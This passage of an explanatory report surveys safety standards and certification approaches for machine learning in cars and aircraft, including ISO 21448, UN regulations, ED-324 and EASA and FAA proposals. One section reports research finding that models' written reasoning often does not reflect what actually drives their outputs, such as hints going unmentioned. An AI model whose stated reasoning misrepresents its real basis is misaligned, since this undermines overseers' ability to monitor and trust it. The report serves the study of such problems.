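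ISO 21448 fits both crashes better. Developers who follow it try to find unknown hazardous situations as well as deal with known ones. Uber could have found its problem by asking what would happen if the classifier's output kept changing. Cruise's problem was harder to foresee, and Koopman reports that employees called tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". He argues that developers' opinions about what is realistic should not replace a systematic search. But no search can show that every hazard has been found, so Kurd and Kelly's objection about unknown hazards applies to cars too.

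ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers much of what the other two leave open about training data and network development. It is a "publicly available specification", a form ISO uses for material that is not yet a full standard. UL 4600 instead lists what a maker's argument must cover, without setting a pass mark or prescribing a technology. This makes it adaptable to new designs, but its value depends on how rigorously the reviewer questions the argument.

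Frequent updates complicate any safety case. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that a traditional safety case changes little between design changes, whereas one for AI needs continual revision. They also warn that arguing a system is "no worse than the baseline" is weaker than deducing its safety from a specification, particularly when nobody certified the baseline. Waymo's comparison with human drivers is an argument of this kind, which is one reason the company treats it as a check on its safety case, not a substitute for it.

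### Rules with legal force

None of these four standards is itself legally required in the United States or the European Union, though carmakers often require their suppliers to follow ISO 26262. United Nations vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, which include EU members and Japan but not the United States.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorway-like roads. The car must avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid. If it needs the driver to take over, it must normally allow at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. It must record when the system was in control, and the approval authority checks how the maker manages safety. Regulation 156 requires the maker to have an audited process for releasing software updates, and to return to the authority if an update affects something the authority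 approved.

The UN forum that writes these regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on a regulation covering automated driving in general. The draft requires an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and reports on how the cars perform in use. Like Regulation 157, it sets requirements for the maker and the car's behaviour but leaves the design of the networks to the maker. Under these rules, a pullover like the Cruise car's would count against a car only if a test or the safety case included that situation.

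### One large network

NTSB investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software recorded a label and a predicted path at every step. Some newer systems have no separate steps for labeling objects and predicting their paths. In these end-to-end designs, one network turns camera images into a path or steering commands, and developers train the whole network together on recorded driving. Tesla moved its driver-assistance software toward this design in 2024.

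An advantage of this design is that a network trained as a whole can learn to keep whatever information helps it drive. In Uber's car, people had decided what the perception software would pass to the prediction software, and their design discarded the pedestrian's history. The drawback is that engineers have fewer components to test separately. They can measure how often a separate detector misses a pedestrian at 50 metres and write a requirement for it. If the network's only output is a path, they can see that the car did not slow down, but not whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected her and wrongly predicted that she would wait.

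Developers can train the network to produce labels and predicted paths as extra outputs, but these may not reveal what controls the car. Suppose a network computes two internal numbers, *a* and *b*. The screen shows a pedestrian if *a* is above 0.5, and the braking force is 10*b*. If *a* responds to pedestrians but *b* responds only to the brake lights of other cars, the screen will correctly show a pedestrian, but the car won't brake for her. Saliency maps have a similar weakness. In both cases, engineers have to change the scene and see whether the car's action changes to find out what controls it.

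### Cars that write down their reasons

In another design, used by Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025), the network writes a short explanation before it chooses a path. It might write that a cyclist is moving around a parked van and that the car should slow down. During training, its developers reward it when the path agrees with the text. After a crash, an investigator can read the explanation, which an ordinary end-to-end network does not provide.

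A network's written explanation can agree with the car's action without having caused it. Suppose a car slows in 100 scenes because the vehicle ahead is braking, and 95 of those scenes also contain a red light. If the network always writes "red light ahead", its explanation will look right in 95 scenes but be wrong about the cause in all 100.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested the cause directly by training driving models with and without different kinds of information. Removing data on the car's own motion and its navigation instructions made the models' driving plans much worse, but removing the written reasoning changed the plans only slightly. The models had apparently learned to plan mostly from the motion data and navigation instructions, and to write plausible reasons alongside.

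Research on general-purpose language models has found similar results. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer training methods may make the text match the action more closely, but developers would have to measure that for each new version.

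Engineers could test whether the text a driving model produces controls the car by editing that text. If they replace "cyclist ahead, slow down" with "road clear" and the path stays the same, the sentence was not controlling the car. If the path changes, the text is more useful as evidence, and a runtime monitor could compare it with the output of a separate detector. The text also adds a new danger in that case, because one wrong sentence could make the car accelerate towards the cyclist.

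## Aviation's draft rules for machine learning

An American carmaker can put a new network on the road without anyone's approval, but an aircraft maker first has to show the regulator that its equipment meets the rules, by a method the regulator accepts. For software, that method is DO-178C. In 2019 two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, set up a joint committee to write an equivalent for machine learning. The committee has not finished, and the European and American regulators still disagree about what kind of evidence matters most.

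### Where the old assumptions fail

Engineers from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other organisations had already looked for gaps in the existing rules. They published their findings in *AFE 87* (2020), a report from AVSI, an industry research cooperative at Texas A&M University.

The existing rules assume that people write down what each component must do and that reviewers can trace each requirement to the code. Neither assumption holds for a neural network. AVSI concluded that a training set is not an adequate substitute for the missing specification, because the data may leave out whole situations.

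These failures also undermine the way aircraft makers use redundancy. Suppose a flight computer breaks down once in 10,000 hours. If three computers fail independently, all three break down in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. But if all three run the same network on the same inputs, and the network gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 hours, all three computers give that answer together. Conventional programs can share mistakes too, but the aviation industry accepts identical copies of them because it trusts careful development to prevent serious design errors. AVSI doubted that this trust could extend to neural networks.

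Much of the old system still works. Engineers can analyse hazards, set requirements for the whole function, control versions and test the finished equipment as before. AVSI called the existing guidance "necessary but insufficient". It is sufficient if engineers use machine learning only as a design aid, for example to tune the feedback in a conventional flight controller, because the result is a fixed set of numbers in an ordinary program, which they can check by the usual methods.

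The joint committee published its own 61-page gap analysis, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of the committee's concerns was how networks would work with conventional equipment. For instance, an autopilot's designers may assume that a position signal is either accurate or marked as invalid. A network that is usually accurate but sometimes wrong without warning violates that assumption, so the designers may have to redesign the autopilot as well.

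Borrowing another industry's standard would not have filled these gaps. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards and guidelines with the objectives the committee was drafting. Only three of the documents covered more than half of the objectives.

### A new layer between old standards

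The committee's draft, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, leaves DO-178C and its companions unchanged. It adds a layer between the rules for whole systems and those for individual pieces of software and hardware. This avoids reopening standards that take years to revise. For example, the current guidance on aircraft electronics, DO-254, dates from 2000. A group began revising it in 2024, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected date for the new edition.

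The new layer applies to a "machine learning constituent". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines this as one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run, assured as a single unit. In a landing camera, the constituent would include the code that crops and rescales each picture, because a different crop can change the network's output. The conventional program that smooths the aircraft's estimated position could remain outside it.

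Developers take the constituent through a W-shaped process like EASA's, and need more evidence if a failure would be more serious. After verifying the trained model, they hand the design to the teams that write the software under DO-178C and build the hardware under DO-254. These teams can show that each part meets its own requirements, but Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that checking the parts separately cannot show whether together they still behave like the trained network. Suppose half of a network runs on one chip and half on another, and each chip's tests allow an error of 0.002. If the second half magnifies differences in its input 20 times, the final answer can be wrong by 0.042 even though both chips passed. Engineers therefore have to compare the assembled version with the trained network.

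The first issue covers only "non-adaptive" networks that learned from labelled examples before deployment, and only up to level C or its equivalents in air traffic control. Developers must still do the usual hazard analysis, and they can't use the standard if the result calls for level A or B. The committee says this is because the technology is new. It has left human factors and information security to separate reports.

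In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is too simple, because it can be true only if developers set a threshold for each dangerous situation. The relief-valve network that always output "closed" would have passed an accuracy threshold of 99.9%.

In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first SAE ballot and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE later gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples, supporting information and a study of reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

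### The European proposal

The delay matters most in Europe, where EASA is already writing rules that refer to the draft. Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends the basic EU aviation regulation so that aviation rules must take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account. These cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

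In November 2025 EASA responded with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI. A second proposal will adapt them to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

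EASA classifies systems by their authority as well as by the harm they could do. According to EASA (2026), a Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system can make decisions or act under a person's oversight. A Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention. The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it also covers unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in unlabelled data. The first issue of ED-324 does not, so a company using that technique would have European requirements to meet but no matching industry standard.

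Under the assurance requirements, developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that separate sets of training, validation and test data represent those conditions. They must also monitor the system in service using measurable indicators, and keep records that investigators can use.

It will be hard to show that the data cover all the permitted conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's suggestion to divide the conditions into boxes and check each one. As with Collins's cells, the number of boxes grows quickly. If engineers describe a landing by ten quantities and divide each quantity's range into five parts, they get almost 10 million boxes. A million test pictures would leave about 90% of them empty. Engineers can exclude impossible combinations, but they have to justify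 each exclusion.

### Explanations for two audiences

EASA's guidance covers explanations for developers and investigators under AI assurance, and explanations for pilots and controllers under human factors.

After an accident, investigators need recorded inputs and outputs to find out why a network failed to detect a runway. During an approach, a message that the camera image of the runway is unclear would help a pilot more than a description of the network's weights.

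Bezzecchi and colleagues list heat maps and rules extracted from the network as possible explanation techniques. Given the mixed results of the medical trials, developers should test such explanations on pilots in a simulator before relying on them, and the tests should include cases where the network's output is wrong. EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". If nobody can fully explain how a network works, EASA expects other safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

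The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that black-box systems are unsuitable for aviation safety and that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as other systems. EASA also says that AI must not lower safety, but it accepts different evidence of this. Requiring people to be able to follow a network's whole calculation would exclude most neural networks, including some that testing could show to be safe enough for a minor task. The association's objection is stronger for networks whose mistakes a pilot can neither recognise nor correct.

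### No learning in flight

All the main texts exclude online learning for now. In 2020 AVSI wrote, "Runtime learning is not permitted once a system is certified for use." The committee's draft allows "only supervised offline learning". EASA told Halldale that under its proposal "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments".

AVSI's reasons go beyond the instability NASA encountered in its F-15. If an airline's 100 aircraft each learned from their own flights, the airline would soon be operating 100 different networks. A mechanic who found a fault in one could not tell which others had it. Pilots who trained on one aircraft might find that another responded differently. Nobody would have checked how the new weights behaved in situations that had not yet occurred.

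Developers may still use data collected in service. AVSI recommended that they use it to retrain the network on the ground, verify the network again and have each new version recertified before release. EASA similarly expects updates to go through a controlled and documented process. This is slower than the American scheme for medical devices, in which a maker can get some changes approved in advance.

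### Trial and error, and aircraft without a pilot

In June, EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which is guidance for future rules and has no legal force. Issue 03 extends the guidance to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts, and to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The consultation closed in August.

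Rules could allow reinforcement learning without allowing online learning, because all the trial and error can take place in a simulator before deployment. But reviewers would have to check what risks the scoring used in training makes acceptable, as well as how well the network learned. Suppose developers of a collision-avoidance network subtract 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an unnecessary turn. If flying straight carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of collision, it loses half a point on average, while turning loses one point. The network should therefore learn to fly straight and accept the risk. The ratio between the two penalties acts as an unstated safety requirement.

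Proposed Issue 03 also covers Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Explanations can't protect a flight if nobody can act on them in time, so the developer then has to rely on the network, its monitor and the fallback, for which the evidence is weakest. The paper completes the technical scope EASA had planned, but the rules EASA has proposed so far cover only systems up to Level 2.

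### The American approach

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of a general set of rules. After meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, it issued a roadmap in 2024 with seven principles, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. Applicants should use existing methods unless those clearly fail, and start with narrow functions whose failure does little harm. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. Systems that stay fixed after training ("learned") come before those that keep learning in use ("learning"). The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because its designers remain accountable for what it does.

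Where existing methods fail, the FAA and the applicant agree on new ones, as they did for the cruise-altitude network. EASA can make similar agreements for individual projects before its rules are ready. These agreements let regulators learn from real products, but each company may have to negotiate again without knowing exactly what earlier applicants had to prove. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on research from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

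The FAA takes part in the joint committee and wants industry to write common standards, but it is concerned that ED-324 emphasises how developers built a network over what the finished network does. It has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then support with evidence. The examples here are for an imaginary network that estimates the distance to a runway:

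| Characteristic | What it covers | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the answers in the developers' data | Within 20 metres on 95% of the pictures |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the permitted conditions | No distance given when the picture contains no runway |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the network is in use | Average error below 15 metres |
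| Confidence | How sure the developers can be of the network's output | 95% confidence that the average error is below that limit |
| Sensitivity | Effect of a change in the input | A 1% change in brightness moves the estimate by less than 5 metres |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Pictures from every permitted distance and kind of weather |

### Evidence about the process or the product

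The FAA is right that a good process does not guarantee a good network. Two teams could meet every objective and have equally good records, but produce networks that disagree on untested inputs because training started from different random weights.

But testing the finished product has its own limit. The 3/*n* rule gives the failure-free flying needed to support the aircraft-level failure limits with 95% confidence:

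| Level | Failure limit per flight hour | Hours needed | With 100 aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Regulators do not require software to meet these rates by itself, so the table is only a guide to what testing can do. It suggests that measured performance could provide most of the evidence at level D and perhaps at level C, but not at B or A. The committee's limit falls at about the point where testing stops being practical, although the committee did not give that as its reason. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives.

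Evidence about the development process can help because tests miss some faults. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 carelessly developed networks have a serious hidden fault, compared with 40 of every 1,000 carefully developed ones, and tests catch three-quarters of these faults. About 6% of the careless group's passing networks would still be faulty, but only about 1% of the careful group's. The test results could look the same for both, so a regulator who ignored the process would miss a roughly sixfold difference in risk.

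Nobody knows the real figures that 200 and 40 stand in for. Littlewood and Strigini complained that conventional practices lack hard evidence, and this applies even more to learning assurance, which has no long service record. Regulators therefore cannot yet treat learning assurance as equivalent to the DO-178C process, even if developers complete every step.

The two regulators are closer in practice than they appear from the argument. EASA requires measured performance, robustness tests and limits on generalisation error. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training software and to concentrate on the fixed network that will fly. The FAA's list includes data completeness, which reviewers cannot judge from the finished network alone. Both kinds of evidence are necessary, and the disagreement is mainly about which should decide a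 doubtful case. A bad test result should always outweigh a good development record. When the tests are good but too few, the record deserves more weight, though it can't make up for a gap as large as the one at level A.

### Whether the limits are too strict

EASA, like the committee, initially excludes levels A and B. One objection is that this treats all networks alike, including the very simple ones that Cofer thinks developers could justify even at level A. In 2020 AVSI could reply that nobody had demonstrated the best verification methods on real systems. That reply is weaker now that verifiers solve the ACAS Xu problems in seconds, but regulators have not agreed how a proof could replace structural coverage. The objection is convincing for small networks with a trusted reference, but not for networks that interpret camera images.

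A more serious complaint is that the limits leave the highest-risk uses without any standard route to approval. Designers can partly work around this because the limits apply to the component that contains the network, not to the whole aircraft function. Under the existing system rules, they can sometimes give a component a lower level if independent equipment protects against its failures. A network could then contribute to a critical function, with most of the safety argument based on a conventional monitor and fallback.

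This works only if conventional equipment can detect the danger and take over. AVSI pointed out that companies want machine learning partly for functions that older technology cannot perform, and that these are the hardest to monitor in this way. If only a camera-based neural network can find the runway, a simple monitor can reject an impossible position but cannot supply the right one. For such uses the complaint is correct. The best reply is that a standard would not help while nobody knows what evidence it should require. A company can still propose a method to the regulator for its own project, but it would first have to work out what evidence is needed.

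The limits are also less strict in practice for small aircraft. EUROCAE explains that a catastrophic failure leads to level A in a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C in many light aircraft. The first issue of ED-324 could therefore cover some networks whose failure would kill the people on board. A separate EUROCAE group is writing a less demanding software standard for lower-risk aviation, and AI is one of the techniques it is considering. Aviation has long accepted more risk in small aircraft, and doing so here would let regulators gain experience where an accident kills fewer people. But the occupants of a light aircraft would then depend on a kind of assurance that regulators do not yet trust for an airliner's most critical functions.
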